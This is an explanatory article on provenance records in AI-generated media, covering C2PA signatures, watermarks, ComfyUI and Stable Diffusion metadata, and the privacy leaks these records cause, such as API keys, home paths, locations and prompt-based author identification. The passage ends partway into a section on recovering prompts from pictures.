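# Metadata and Watermarks in AI-Generated Content: Tracing Origin and Protecting Users' Privacy

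## What is recorded when an AI system makes a file?

The provenance of a digital file is where its content came from and what people or programs did to it afterwards. Generative AI systems, which produce images, sound, video, text or code on request, can record this history when they make a file. A newspaper or platform can use the record to trace a picture back to the software that produced it. The record can also reveal information about the person who requested the picture, sometimes without their knowledge.

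When someone types a prompt into an AI system and saves the resulting picture of a lighthouse at dusk as a PNG file, information about how it was made can be recorded in four places. The file may contain readable text alongside the image data, including the prompt. It may also contain a signed statement of origin. The pixels may contain a pattern that software can detect but people can't see. The provider (the company or project that supplies the AI system) may also have an entry in its own database, which remains there whatever happens to the file.

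Few tools use all four. ChatGPT's images carry a signed statement and a pixel pattern, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). ComfyUI, an open-source image generator, writes the prompt and settings into the file as plain text. When someone runs such a program entirely on their own computer, there may be no provider database.

### Text, manifest, pixels and database

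*Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft technical report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), sorts the available techniques into provenance metadata, watermarks and fingerprints. It divides the metadata into secure and non-secure kinds, depending on whether a cryptographic signature protects it.

Plain metadata is unsigned text stored in a file beside the content. Cameras have long used the EXIF format to record details such as the time of capture and the device. ComfyUI's documentation page *Workflow Metadata* compares the program's metadata to saving a picture together with its recipe. One field holds the instructions that the program executed, and another holds the whole layout of the user's workspace. Anyone can edit these fields, and the page warns that they do not prove who created or modified a file.

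A C2PA manifest is the secure kind of metadata. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry standards body, publishes the format, which the public knows as Content Credentials. A manifest is a digitally signed set of assertions, each a single statement about the file (for example, that an AI model created the image).

A robust watermark is an imperceptible signal in the pixels, sound or word choices, designed to survive ordinary editing. An encoder makes slight changes to the content, and a decoder later looks for them. The signal may also carry information, called its payload, which can be as little as a reference number for a fuller record stored elsewhere. A visible watermark is a logo or label that anyone can see, and a fragile watermark breaks at the first mild change, which reveals tampering.

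A fingerprint is a short code that the provider computes from the finished picture and stores, adding nothing to the file. When a copy turns up later, the provider computes the code again and looks for a match. OpenAI had internal search tools with a similar purpose for Sora, the video service it closed in April 2026. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) reports that these image and audio searches could trace videos to Sora "with high accuracy".

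The generation log is the provider's record of who requested which output and when. It falls outside Microsoft's three classes, but it matters greatly for privacy because the user never handles it and cannot delete it from a file. The European Union's code of practice on marking AI content treats "fingerprinting or logging" as one optional method in addition to metadata and watermarks, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026). The two differ for the user because a provider can store a fingerprint without a name attached, whereas a log of requests normally points to an account.

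People often confuse these terms in public debate. In *AI Watermarking*, Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) examined 49 policy documents from the United States and the EU, most of them bills. In some, "watermarking" meant only hidden signals, in others it also included metadata, and in others it covered every means of tracking content. A legislator who calls for "watermarks" may therefore be asking for a pattern in the pixels or for a signed text file, and the two affect users very differently.

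### Hashes and signatures

A C2PA manifest differs from a plain text note in using two cryptographic tools. The first is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short code of fixed length. SHA-256, a standard hash function that C2PA manifests can use, produces a 256-bit code, so there are 2^256, or about 10^77, possible codes. The same file always gives the same code. If a single pixel of the lighthouse image changes, the code changes completely, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file that matches a given code. C2PA's explainer compares the file and its manifest to two pieces of a unique puzzle that no longer fit together if either is altered even slightly.

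A hash of this sort, called a hard hash, matches only exact copies. If someone saves the lighthouse picture again at slightly lower quality, it looks the same but its hash no longer matches. Fingerprinting systems that have to recognise such copies use soft hashes, which are computed from a reduced version of the picture so that minor edits leave the code unchanged. However, two different pictures can share a soft hash, and an attacker can deliberately create such a collision, so Young and colleagues recommend that a person review possible matches.

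A hash alone does not protect a record, because anyone who alters the picture can compute the new hash and write it in place of the old one. A digital signature makes such a change detectable. The signer has two mathematically linked keys, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. To sign a statement *m*, software computes its hash H(*m*) and uses the private key to turn that hash into a signature *s*. Anyone with *m*, *s* and the public key can then check the signature. The check succeeds only if the matching private key produced *s* for exactly that statement. A certificate ties the public key to a named organisation or product, and the checking software compares it with a list of trusted certificates.

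In the lighthouse file, the manifest contains the hash of the picture, and the signature covers the manifest. If someone repaints the sky, the hash no longer matches, and if they change the assertion "made with AI", the signature is no longer valid. But if they delete the whole manifest, the file looks like any other file that never had one.

The private key that signs a file belongs to the software or device that made the file, or to the company behind it. When someone generates a picture with OpenAI's tools, OpenAI signs it. A valid signature therefore identifies a provider, and the user is not identified unless someone adds a further assertion.

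### Four questions about the same picture

People use these records to answer four questions that are easy to confuse: whether AI was used, which system made the file, what instructions the system received, and who asked for the file. The table shows where each answer may be found. It has no row for fingerprints because a fingerprint only leads to a stored entry, and the information available depends on what that entry contains.

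| Record | Was AI used? | Which system? | With what instructions? | At whose request? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain metadata | Usually clear from the fields | Often, by model name | Often in full | Not by design, though names can slip in |
| C2PA manifest | Yes, as an assertion | Signer, often with model and time | Only if the signer includes them | Only if someone adds an identity assertion |
| Robust watermark | Yes, if detected | Usually the provider | Only through a linked record | Only through a linked record |
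| Generation log | Yes | Yes | If the provider keeps prompts | Yes, at least the account |

Recording only that AI was used is enough for a platform to label the lighthouse, and it reveals one fact about the user. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes a mark that reveals little more. Detection gives a likelihood that Claude, the company's AI model, was involved in a text, and neither the watermark nor its secret key can be used to identify the user, the organisation or the conversation. That one fact can still matter to the user, because the mark does not distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited.

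An investigator or an injured party can use the name of the system to work out which company to approach. OpenAI's *Content provenance*, a guide for developers, gives a sample result for an image in which the issuer is OpenAI, the model is "gpt-image", and the generation time is accurate to the second. None of these details names a person, but anyone with access to the provider's log could use the exact time to narrow the search for the user considerably.

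A prompt is evidence of what the user intended. If two people publish near-identical pictures of a flooded street, only the prompts may show that one asked for a film set and the other for a news photograph of a disaster in a named town. Prompts are also where users unintentionally reveal the most about themselves. In *API Keys Leaking in PNG Metadata of AI Images*, an investigation for the company Truffle Security, Marshall collected images that people had posted in public chat communities and read the text inside them. One file contained a private note about a dungeon map that its writer had drawn on graph paper around 1985, while playing a game on a Commodore 64. Such a note need not affect the picture, but ComfyUI had saved everything on the user's screen.

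Recording who requested a picture is most useful when someone has used it to do harm, but it also exposes users who have done nothing wrong. C2PA leaves personal identity out of its core specification and allows it through extensions, with a warning about privacy. In one of C2PA's own examples, a human rights defender films police violence, and the organisation that receives the footage removes the information about the defender before using the recording as evidence. WITNESS (2026), an organisation that supports people who document abuses on video, asked the EU to keep personally identifiable information out of marks and provenance data by default. IPTC (2026), the press industry's metadata standards body, quotes the EU's code as encouraging richer metadata "without including privacy-sensitive or business-sensitive information". Young and colleagues also want privacy to be a critical component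 of provenance law, but they see value in recording identity when a person or organisation chooses to include it, as a photographer might for credit.

Each further answer makes it easier to hold someone responsible and harder for an ordinary user to stay private. But a file doesn't have to contain all four answers. It can record that AI made it and which system did so, while the prompt and the account remain with the provider, if the provider keeps them at all. Consistent with this, OpenAI's guide to its checking tool tells developers not to infer a prompt, an account or an individual creator from a result.

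### Provenance and truth

An image can mislead even when its provenance record is authentic. The signature covers the file and the assertions about it, but not a caption someone adds later. A genuine photograph of an old flood, with a valid manifest from the camera, becomes a false report when someone posts it as today's news. Conversely, a diagram drawn by an AI system may be accurate. Young and colleagues write that "validated provenance data is not proof that the content is true". A reader's confidence in the content should depend on how much they trust the signer.

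The assertions can also be false when they are signed, and the signature shows only that they have not changed since. Young and colleagues describe an attack in which someone generates a picture with AI, removes its marks, takes a screenshot and signs the screenshot with a certificate stolen from another device, adding the assertion that a camera took the picture. The signature is mathematically valid, so only an up-to-date list of stolen or untrustworthy certificates would expose the fraud.

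The most awkward case that Young and colleagues describe involves no false statement. An attacker takes a real photograph and uses an AI tool to erase some trivial detail. The tool signs the result and correctly records that AI modified part of it. A website that reduces this record to the label "AI" then discredits a real event. As a remedy, the researchers propose showing viewers which region changed, with a thumbnail of the original, so that viewers can judge whether the edit matters.

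### When no mark is found

If the lighthouse picture turns up on a website with no manifest and no detectable watermark, that does not prove a person painted or photographed it. The system may never have marked it. Older models predate these techniques, users of ComfyUI can switch the metadata off, and Young and colleagues expect malicious content from open-source models to carry no such disclosures. The picture may also have lost its marks through a screenshot, a file conversion or an upload. Or the checker may have used the wrong detector, since OpenAI's public tool looks only for OpenAI's signals and Anthropic's key cannot be used to find another company's watermark. According to OpenAI's help page, an empty result means only that the tool found no supported signal in that file.

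A missing mark is weak evidence that a picture was made by a person. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 per cent of a set of pictures come from AI systems, that the available tools can find a mark in half of those, and that no human-made picture has one. Of every 100 pictures, 20 AI-made and 60 human-made ones would show no mark, so an unmarked picture would have a 25 per cent chance of being AI-made, down from 40 per cent before the check. If nine in ten AI pictures had no findable mark, the chance would fall only to 37.5 per cent. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on the share of AI-made files that keep their marks, which varies with the tool, the platform and the motives of whoever posted the picture.

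It is a mistake to treat every unmarked file as suspect. C2PA's explainer answers "Maybe" to the question of whether to distrust media without Content Credentials, and adds that the standard is optional and not meant to create a second class of media. Young and colleagues nevertheless expect that as signed files become common, people may grow more sceptical of the rest. That scepticism would harm people such as a witness filming an atrocity on a phone that cannot sign files.

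## What do prompts and settings stored in a file show about its origin?

A file that still has its plain metadata may contain enough detail for someone else to make nearly the same picture. But the text is only stored alongside the picture, so a person can change either one without changing the other. Readers therefore need to know what the entries mean and how to check them.

### The ComfyUI record

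ComfyUI users make a picture by connecting boxes, called nodes, on a canvas. One node loads an AI model, another holds the prompt, another turns random noise into an image, and the last saves the result. When the last node saves a PNG, it adds two entries in JSON, a format for structured data that anyone can open in a text editor. The entries go in tEXt chunks, which the PNG format provides for text, so they don't alter the image.

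The "prompt" entry lists the nodes and inputs that ComfyUI needs to run the job. For the lighthouse picture, part of it might look like this (the values are invented):

```json
"3": {"class_type": "KSampler",
      "inputs": {"seed": 20261, "steps": 25, "cfg": 7,
                 "sampler_name": "euler",
                 "model": ["4", 0], "positive": ["6", 0]}},
"4": {"class_type": "CheckpointLoaderSimple",
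      "inputs": {"ckpt_name": "harbour_v2.safetensors"}},
"6": {"class_type": "CLIPTextEncode",
      "inputs": {"text": "a lighthouse at dusk, calm sea",
                 "clip": ["4", 1]}}
```

The pair `["6", 0]` means that node 3, which makes the image, takes its prompt from the first output of node 6. A reader can follow such links back from the node that saved the file to work out which text and model were used to make the image.

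The "workflow" entry holds the whole canvas, including nodes that the user had switched off, which Marshall noticed disappear from "prompt". If the canvas also held an unused prompt for a shipwreck, a careless reader of "workflow" could conclude that the lighthouse began as a shipwreck. The "prompt" entry is the better guide to what ran, while ComfyUI uses "workflow" to rebuild the canvas. According to ComfyUI's documentation, a file can contain either entry without the other.

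The program stores the same two entries in EXIF tags in animated WebP files and in the video container's tags in MP4 and WebM files.

Software can follow the links automatically, within limits. *An Edge-First Multimodal Asset Management Studio and Retrieval Engine* (Lin, 2026) presents a program that organises AI-generated pictures on the user's own computer. It recognises common node types and traces their links back to the prompt. Lin warns that disconnected nodes, and custom nodes written by other users, can make it unclear which text belongs to the picture. The program read all 53 annotated fields correctly in a test on seven valid files, but Lin assembled that small set to catch programming errors, so the result is weak evidence of how well the program would handle the variety of files that people share.

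### The web UI's text and the IPTC field

Stable Diffusion web UI, another open-source image generator, writes one block of text under the keyword "parameters". It contains the prompt, the negative prompt (what the picture should avoid) and a hash of the model file, according to CodeShack, which offers an online tool for reading PNG text. In JPEG files, the settings go into the EXIF user comment, which is where the extension on Ecosyste.ms' *SD Fast PNG Info* page looks for them. The same lighthouse might have this text:

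```
a lighthouse at dusk, calm sea
Negative prompt: people, text
Steps: 25, Sampler: Euler, CFG scale: 7, Seed: 20261,
Size: 768x512, Model hash: 3f9a1c07be, Model: harbour_v2
```

This is easier to read than the ComfyUI record, but it has no diagram of how the parts fit together. The model hash distinguishes different models that have the same file name, whereas the ComfyUI example above has only the name.

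The press industry's field, IPTC's Digital Source Type, is much less detailed and takes one value from a fixed list. *Explaining IPTC metadata* (Rijo, 2026) sets out the main values. These include "digitalCapture" for a camera original, "trainedAlgorithmicMedia" for a picture from a text-to-image model, and "compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia" for a photograph that someone altered with generative AI. Google's shopping service has required "trainedAlgorithmicMedia" on AI-generated product images since February 2024. IPTC deliberately left "deepfake" off the list because it wanted the field to describe how someone made a file, not what they intended by it.

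The field on its own records only whether AI was used. Version 2025.1 of the IPTC standard added optional fields for the AI system, its version, the prompt and the prompt writer's name, so a file that follows the standard can now identify a person by name. Before that version, *Proposed Fields to Record generative AI details* (Riecks, 2025) summarised IPTC's advice for AI images as leaving the Creator field empty and naming the person as a contributor.

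### Making the picture again

Stable Diffusion and similar systems are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it little by little until a picture appears. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* explains that the seed is a number that determines the starting noise. A user who keeps the prompt but changes the seed therefore gets a different picture. The table shows what each entry in the example contributes.

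| Entry | What it controls | What the reader still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Model: harbour_v2 | The trained network that makes the picture | The model file, often several gigabytes |
| Prompt | Subject and style | Software that interprets the text in the same way |
| Sampler and steps: Euler, 25 | The method for removing noise, and the number of rounds | The same version of that method |
| CFG scale: 7 | How strongly the prompt steers the picture | Nothing further |
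| Seed: 20261 | The starting noise | The same picture size and random number generator |

The saved workflow includes the names of the model files, input images and custom node packages used but, according to ComfyUI's documentation, not the files themselves. If the lighthouse image began as a holiday photograph that the user asked the model to repaint, the workflow contains the photograph's file name but not the photograph.

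Missing parts are a common problem. For *ComfyUI-R1* (2025), which trained an AI model to write ComfyUI workflows, researchers collected about 27,000 workflows from sharing sites and code repositories. They kept 3,917, about one in seven, after removing those that failed ComfyUI's rules for execution or used nodes missing from their own catalogue. Some of the rejected workflows would presumably run with the right add-ons.

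Even a reader with every file may get a slightly different picture, because some updates to the program change the result for the same settings. Stable Diffusion web UI's *Seed breaking changes* lists these updates. Until January 2023, for example, a bug made the program replace an emphasised word with a single bracket when the user combined two features of the prompt syntax. Someone who reruns such a prompt today gives the model different words than it received at the time, although the stored text is identical.

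Hardware and software versions also affect the result. Many of these programs run on the PyTorch software library, and PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026) does not guarantee identical results across versions or platforms, or between a computer's main processor and its graphics card, even with the same seed. Because the two kinds of processor generate random numbers differently, Hugging Face's *Reproducibility*, a guide for users of its image-generation library, recommends always drawing the starting noise on the main processor. The guide aims for results that match within a tolerance, so a realistic goal for the lighthouse is the same composition with small differences in the pixels.

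### Why users keep the settings, and what researchers learn from them

Most people keep these records for convenience. A ComfyUI user can drag an old picture onto the canvas, get the whole workflow back, and change one detail. They can also send the picture to a friend as a working example to learn from. Some users also want the data to survive editing. In *PNG chunk info import-export* (2023), a request on Adobe's forum, a Stable Diffusion user asked for Photoshop and Lightroom to read and keep it.

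People with harmful aims learn from the records in the same way. *Unveiling AI's Threats to Child Protection* (2025) examined forums where abusers discussed making sexual images of children. One user there pointed others to the prompts in the EXIF data of existing images.

Researchers use public prompts and settings to study what people do with image generators. An early collection, *DiffusionDB* (2022), matched pictures from Stable Diffusion's public chat server with their prompts, settings, seeds and requesters' usernames. This information came from the chat pages, not the image files. Later work has relied heavily on Civitai, a website where people share image models and the pictures they make with them, often with the settings visible. Some of this research does not concern abuse. *ImageGem* (2025), for instance, used Civitai data to study how image models could adapt to individual taste.

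Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Use of Abusive Generative AI Models on Civitai*, collected data on 2.74 million pictures, including the model behind each picture and the prompts for 56 per cent of them. This let them distinguish a model's intended purpose from how people used it. They found that 37 per cent of the "not safe for work" pictures came from models not intended for such content, whose users had asked for it in the prompt. A website that removed only the explicit models would have kept the models that produced these pictures.

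In *Civiverse*, De Rosa Palmini, Wagner and Cetinic (2024) split millions of prompts into their comma-separated phrases. The most common were "masterpiece" and "best quality", and in negative prompts the most common was "bad anatomy". These stock phrases for improving a picture reveal little about what a particular user wanted to show.

*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025), the largest of these studies, covers more than 40 million pictures. The share rated above "safe for all ages" rose from 41 per cent in January 2023 to 80 per cent in December 2024. The researchers also counted 33,804 adapters (small add-on files that specialise a model) that reproduced identifiable people, about 15 per cent of all adapters on Civitai. Both findings come from Civitai's own ratings and labels, so they don't depend on users leaving their settings intact. *Video Deepfake Abuse*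 (2025) reports that Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, after new regulations and pressure from payment companies.

All of these datasets are limited to what people chose to post. They omit pictures that were never uploaded, and uploaders can leave out the prompt. False records are a smaller worry for this kind of research than for a dispute about a single picture, because a few thousand invented prompts would hardly change a percentage based on millions, while one can decide the dispute.

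### Can anyone rely on an unsigned record?

Changing a record takes no special skill. Rijo describes how one command in ExifTool, a free program, adds the IPTC value for AI-generated media to a JPEG, and how the same command with an empty value deletes it. Neither change leaves a trace in the file. ComfyUI Wiki's *ComfyUI Embedded Workflow Editor* page presents an official tool that lets users replace the workflow in a picture, video or sound file from their browser. ComfyOnline's *ComfyUI PNG Metadata* page describes an add-on that makes ComfyUI write a "parameters" entry in the web UI's style, so that tools built for one program can read pictures from the other. The format of the text therefore doesn't prove which program made the file.

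Someone could copy the lighthouse recipe into a genuine photograph of a lighthouse, making it look AI-generated to any software that trusts the text. Someone who had asked for a news photograph of a flooded street could also change the stored prompt to "film set, flooded street" before an investigator saw the file. ComfyUI advises developers to treat the metadata as "optional and untrusted input". *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025) suggests adding a cryptographic signature to prevent such edits.

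An unsigned record is still useful as a lead, because an investigator can test it. The most direct test is to generate the image again. Suppose the investigator obtains harbour_v2, enters the stored prompt and settings, and gets a lighthouse with the same rocks, clouds and reflections in the water. A different seed would have produced a different scene, so the picture almost certainly came from that model with those settings. The same test would probably expose the altered flood prompt, because adding "film set" changes the image even when the seed stays the same.

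A failed rerun is much weaker evidence. The record may be false, but the investigator may also be using the wrong software version or a different graphics card, or lack an add-on. The model may have disappeared from the site that hosted it, although copies often survive elsewhere. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) identified 23,947 models that their makers advertised for uses prohibited or restricted by the hosting sites' rules. About 12 per cent of these were still accessible through an archive site after the original platform banned them.

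A successful rerun also does not by itself prove that AI invented the scene. If the recipe starts from an input image and changes it only slightly, the output will resemble the input whatever the prompt says. A forger could use a real photograph as the input and present the nearly identical result as AI's invention, so the investigator also has to check where the input came from. A rerun tests only the entries that affect the picture. It cannot confirm the date, a note on the canvas, or the name in the IPTC field for the prompt's writer. Anyone who downloads the lighthouse file can rerun its recipe, so being able to rerun it does not show who wrote it.

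When the settings are missing or doubtful, researchers can look for signs of the model in the picture itself. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, examined sexual images of real people on the forum 4chan with a commercial classifier that ranks the likely source models. The classifier attributed 42.4 per cent of the fully synthetic images to the Stable Diffusion family. The researchers left out photographs in which AI had altered only the clothing, because the classifier often mistakes these for real photographs. They also accepted the top-ranked model for each image, which is reasonable for an overall estimate but risky for an accusation about one file.

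*Provenance Signatures for Low Rank Adaptations of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a signature for identifying the model or adapter used to make a picture. At each step, a diffusion model estimates the direction in which to change a noisy picture to make it more realistic. When the picture is already close to realistic, different models give measurably different directions, and the pattern of these directions serves as the signature. Computing it requires access to the models' internal calculations, so the method suits cases where the investigator has a short list of suspected models and can run them. If the signature matched the model name in the file, that would support the record, but it would not confirm the prompt or who made the picture.

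An independent copy is more useful than any of these tests for establishing who had the picture and when. Civitai's data include a timestamp and username for each picture, along with its settings. If the site's entry for the lighthouse is older than the dispute and has the same prompt, the person who now holds the file cannot have invented that prompt after the dispute began. The entry also shows which account posted the picture, though the account's owner may have copied it from someone else.

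## What do these stored settings reveal about the user?

The details that help an investigator test a picture's origin come from the user's computer, and some of them are private. A sampler name or a seed reveals almost nothing about the user, but a folder path can contain their name, a note can describe their plans, and a text box can hold the key to a paid account. ComfyUI saves all of this by default, so people post it without choosing to.

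### A scan of 2.49 million images

Marshall measured how often this happens on Discord, a chat service. He downloaded 2.49 million image attachments from ten of its most popular AI image-making communities, decoded the text in the PNG files, and searched it for leaked keys with Truffle Security's program. He counted a key only if it still worked. His article has no date, but Truffle Security's blog index, *The Dig*, lists it next to the release notes for August 2026.

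Of these images, 159,752 (about 6.4 per cent) contained ComfyUI metadata. The table shows what else Marshall found in them.

| Found in the metadata | Images | Share of the 159,752 | What a stranger gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path to the user's home folder | 7,477 | 4.7% | The account name on the computer, which may be a real name |
| System prompts, private notes or a model's reasoning | 5,782 | 3.6% | Text that the user may never have meant to publish |
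| Working API key | 681 | 0.43% | Use of an online service through the owner's account |
| Google Drive link | 169 | 0.11% | Access to the shared files or folders |

Some ComfyUI users have a language model write or improve their image prompts, and the model's standing instructions, called a system prompt, end up in the image file. Marshall also found the model's reasoning in some files, because a node had displayed it on the canvas.

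Folder paths can reveal more than a name. One path linked a Windows username to a cloud storage account and a YouTube channel. Another user had trained an add-on model on pictures of one person, and the path contained both their names. The person pictured may never have used ComfyUI.

These figures count images, not people. One Gemini key appeared in 49 pictures, so the number of users who leaked a key may be far below 681. An image can also belong in several rows of the table. The ten communities attract enthusiasts, who are probably more likely than casual users to install add-ons that handle keys, so the shares don't apply to AI images in general. On the other hand, Marshall left out keys that had stopped working. He also found email addresses, location data and the addresses of machines on home networks, but gave no totals for them. Truffle Security has a commercial interest in the problem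 because it sells software that finds leaked keys, but its evidence is hard to dispute when the keys still work.

### How a switched-off node leaks its key

An API key is a string of characters that a program sends to an online service to identify the account behind a request. Anyone who has the key can send requests under that account.

Suppose the person making the lighthouse picture wants Google's Gemini model to improve the prompt, and installs a node that another user wrote for this purpose. According to Marshall, ComfyUI gives the writers of such nodes no special field for secrets. The user therefore pastes the Gemini API key into an ordinary text box, like the one for a prompt. Later the user decides to write the prompt without help and sets the node to "bypass", so ComfyUI skips it.

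The skipped node disappears from the saved picture's "prompt" entry but stays in "workflow", where it might look like this (the values are invented):

```json
{"id": 12, "type": "PromptPolisher", "mode": 4,
 "widgets_values": ["KEY-7f3a-not-a-real-key",
                    "make it moodier"]}
```

Mode 4 means that the user bypassed the node, but the file still contains the key in plain text, and anyone who downloads the file can read it. Muting the node doesn't remove the key either. The key is left out only if the user deletes the node from the canvas before generating the image.

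ComfyUI's developers mask the keys in their own nodes for paid services, and Marshall found no official node that leaked one. The leaks come from third-party nodes, of which there are thousands. Marshall reproduced the problem with a Gemini package that had more than 138,000 downloads.

A stolen key can cost its owner a lot of money. *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that attackers used a key belonging to METR, which evaluates AI models, for three weeks. Nothing connects that theft to image metadata, and a hobbyist's account would presumably run out of credit much sooner. But leaked credentials often stay exposed for months or years, according to *Keys on Doormats* (Durumeric, 2026), which found 1,748 of them in an analysis of 10 million websites.

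Copies add to the difficulty. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) describes a working cloud key that someone had pasted into a chatbot along with some code. The conversation became part of a public dataset, which others copied about 18 times. A picture can spread in the same way. The owner of a key can make every copy useless by cancelling it, but there is no similar fix for a home address exposed by a picture.

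### Locations and input photographs

Many phones record where the user took a photograph. If someone uses ComfyUI to turn the photograph into a painting, the painting's file can include the location. Marshall found images with coordinates that pointed to specific residential neighbourhoods.

The phone writes the coordinates into the photograph's EXIF data as fractions, so a latitude of 51/1, 30/1, 2641/100 means 51 degrees, 30 minutes and 26.41 seconds. One second of latitude is about 31 metres, so the format can record a position to within about 30 centimetres, which is finer than a phone normally measures. When the user loads the photograph as the starting image, the model changes its pixels and might turn the street outside the user's home into a harbour. If a node copies the EXIF data into the new file, the coordinates still give the location of the street.

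Marshall doesn't identify the node that does this. According to ComfyUI's documentation, the built-in nodes save the prompt and the workflow, and custom nodes can write additional fields, so a custom node is the more likely cause.

The metadata can also contain the input photograph itself. A workflow normally includes only the photograph's file name, but some workflows receive the picture as base64, an encoding that turns any file into text. ComfyUI can then save that text in the generated image's metadata. UpGuard (2025), a security company, found such a case while studying 60 ComfyUI servers that their operators had left open to the internet. The metadata of the generated PNGs contained the prompts and the original photographs of real women, so someone removed from the visible picture may still be in the file. UpGuard describes only one case, which doesn't show how common the problem is.

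### Can users turn the metadata off?

In about August 2026, Marshall reported that the open-source version of ComfyUI had a setting to disable metadata but that the official desktop application did not show it in its interface. According to ComfyUI's documentation as of 24 October 2026, users of the desktop application can open Settings, then Server-Config, and enable "Disable saving prompt metadata in files". ComfyUI Wiki's *ComfyUI Server Configuration*, a community guide to the application's older version 0.4.5, lists a switch with almost the same name.

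A redesign may explain the disagreement. ComfyUI has a new desktop application and now calls the earlier one Legacy Desktop. On 23 November 2026, ComfyUI's *Comfy Desktop Settings* listed no metadata switch among the new application's general settings. Users can still stop ComfyUI from saving the workflow by adding the startup argument `--disable-metadata` to each installation. If Marshall tested the new application, he and the documentation may both be right, but about different versions.

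A user who turns the metadata off can't later recover the workflow from a picture. Marshall instead recommends stripping the metadata before posting, although this can conflict with rules against removing provenance data. His method writes a clean copy and leaves the original unchanged, so the user keeps the workflow. In his demonstration, the key-finding program found two working keys in the original and none in the copy.

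### What people disclose in prompts

Keys and folder paths appear in a small share of files, but almost every file with ComfyUI metadata contains a prompt. Marshall did not sort the prompts by subject, so his scan does not measure how many were sensitive.

A prompt can include facts that never appear in the picture. Suppose a designer makes the lighthouse image for a hotel chain and types "lighthouse at dusk, for the Harbour Hotels launch in Whitby next May". Anyone who reads the metadata learns the client, the town and the month of the launch. UpGuard warns that brand names and other internal information can leak this way. It found small companies running ComfyUI as a commercial service, and one server was producing pictures for a clothing retailer. A business that buys pictures from such a supplier may publish them without knowing that the files contain the supplier's prompts.

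The wording of a prompt can also be a trade secret. *PROMPTMINER* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that a good prompt can take expertise and many attempts to write, and that people sell prompts on marketplaces such as PromptBase. If a seller posts a sample picture with the prompt still in its metadata, viewers can copy the prompt without buying it.

Stored prompts can reveal health information just as easily. A parent with epilepsy might ask for a drawing to help explain the condition to a child. The drawing may show only a family at breakfast, but the prompt names the condition and shows that the parent has it.

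Prompts about sex can build up into a long record of one person's tastes. In *Leaky Diffusion*, a 2025 study, Lepipas, Charalambides and colleagues searched DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts and pictures from Stable Diffusion's chat server. They identified 115 people who had each made at least 100 pictures that a safety classifier rated as unsafe, and many of these pictures contained nudity.

Political pictures carry a different risk, because some governments prosecute artists for their work. People who make such pictures may rely on a pseudonym, as most users of image generators seem to do in public. Lepipas and colleagues collected usernames from four Reddit communities about these tools and judged that fewer than 1 per cent were real names.

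### Recognising the author

A pseudonym gives less protection if other people can recognise its owner's prompts or pictures. To test this, Lepipas and colleagues randomly chose 100 of the 3,947 people in DiffusionDB who had written at least 100 prompts. They trained classifiers on labelled examples from each person, then tested whether the classifiers could identify the author of new material. Each classifier used prompts, pictures, or both.

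The table gives the results with 70 training examples per person. "Top five" means the classifier's five best guesses included the right name.

| Material | First guess, 100 people | Top five, 100 people | First guess, 200 people | Top five, 200 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 69% | 82% | 69% | 79% |
| Picture only | 60% | 79% | 53% | 72% |
| Both | 78% | 88% | 75% | 86% |
| Chance | 1% | 5% | 0.5% | 2.5% |

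These figures come from the study's appendix. Its main text gives 77 per cent, not 82, for the top five with prompts only.

The picture-only results matter most to someone who has removed the metadata. The classifiers in that test used CLIP, a model that converts pictures and text into lists of numbers so that a picture and a matching description get similar lists. People tend to return to the same subjects and styles, and these habits remain visible in the pictures. For prompts, even a simple classifier that used only the words a person chose, and not their order, did well.

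To use the method, an attacker needs dozens of examples already known to be the target's, so the people most at risk are those who post a lot under their own name and also use a pseudonym. The test may have been easier than a real case because the researchers removed only exact duplicates from DiffusionDB. If someone had reworded the same idea ten times, some versions could have been in the training material and others in the test.

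A real forum also contains strangers whom the attacker has never studied. When Lepipas and colleagues added strangers to the prompt-only test, the first guess was right 75 per cent of the time with five strangers per target, and 63 per cent with about 90 per target. In the tests with up to 20 strangers per target, each stranger contributed only five prompts, so strangers made up less of the material than these ratios suggest. Overall accuracy also doesn't show how often the classifier attributed a stranger's prompt to a target, which someone facing a false accusation would need to know.

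Rewording the prompts before making the pictures gives some protection. When the researchers used the language model Llama 3 to paraphrase the prompts, top-five accuracy fell to 34 per cent, but it rose to 63 per cent when they also trained the classifier on paraphrased prompts. Paraphrasing also changed the pictures, few of which matched the original request well.

Lepipas and colleagues suggest that the police could use the same method to find people who make illegal images. When the classifier had only the picture, its top five guesses included the right person for 74 per cent of pictures rated unsafe. An investigator could use such a list to decide where to look first, but the author would be missing from it in about a quarter of cases.

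### Can a picture reveal an illness?

The same study tested whether signs of dementia in a person's words can carry over into a generated picture. It used recordings of 156 people, half of them with dementia, describing the same drawing of a kitchen scene. The researchers gave the transcripts to Stable Diffusion as prompts. One classifier used only CLIP's encoding of the text and distinguished the two groups with 83 per cent accuracy. Another used only the generated pictures and reached 75 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

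The result for pictures is uncertain because the test set had only about 47 descriptions, which gives a margin of error of roughly 12 percentage points in each direction, and because the researchers reported the best of several classifiers. The participants also spoke their descriptions instead of typing them. When the same group later removed words such as "um" and "well" from the transcripts, accuracy with the pictures fell by more than 10 per cent, and few people type "um" into an image generator. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that traces of an illness can survive the conversion from text to picture, but weak evidence that ordinary prompts would expose someone's diagnosis.

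### Recovering a prompt from the picture

Removing the metadata doesn't always keep the prompt secret, because researchers can reconstruct a similar one from the picture. They call this prompt stealing or prompt inversion. They measure how closely the reconstructed prompt matches the original in meaning, and how closely a new picture made from it matches the original picture. Both scores usually have a maximum of 1.

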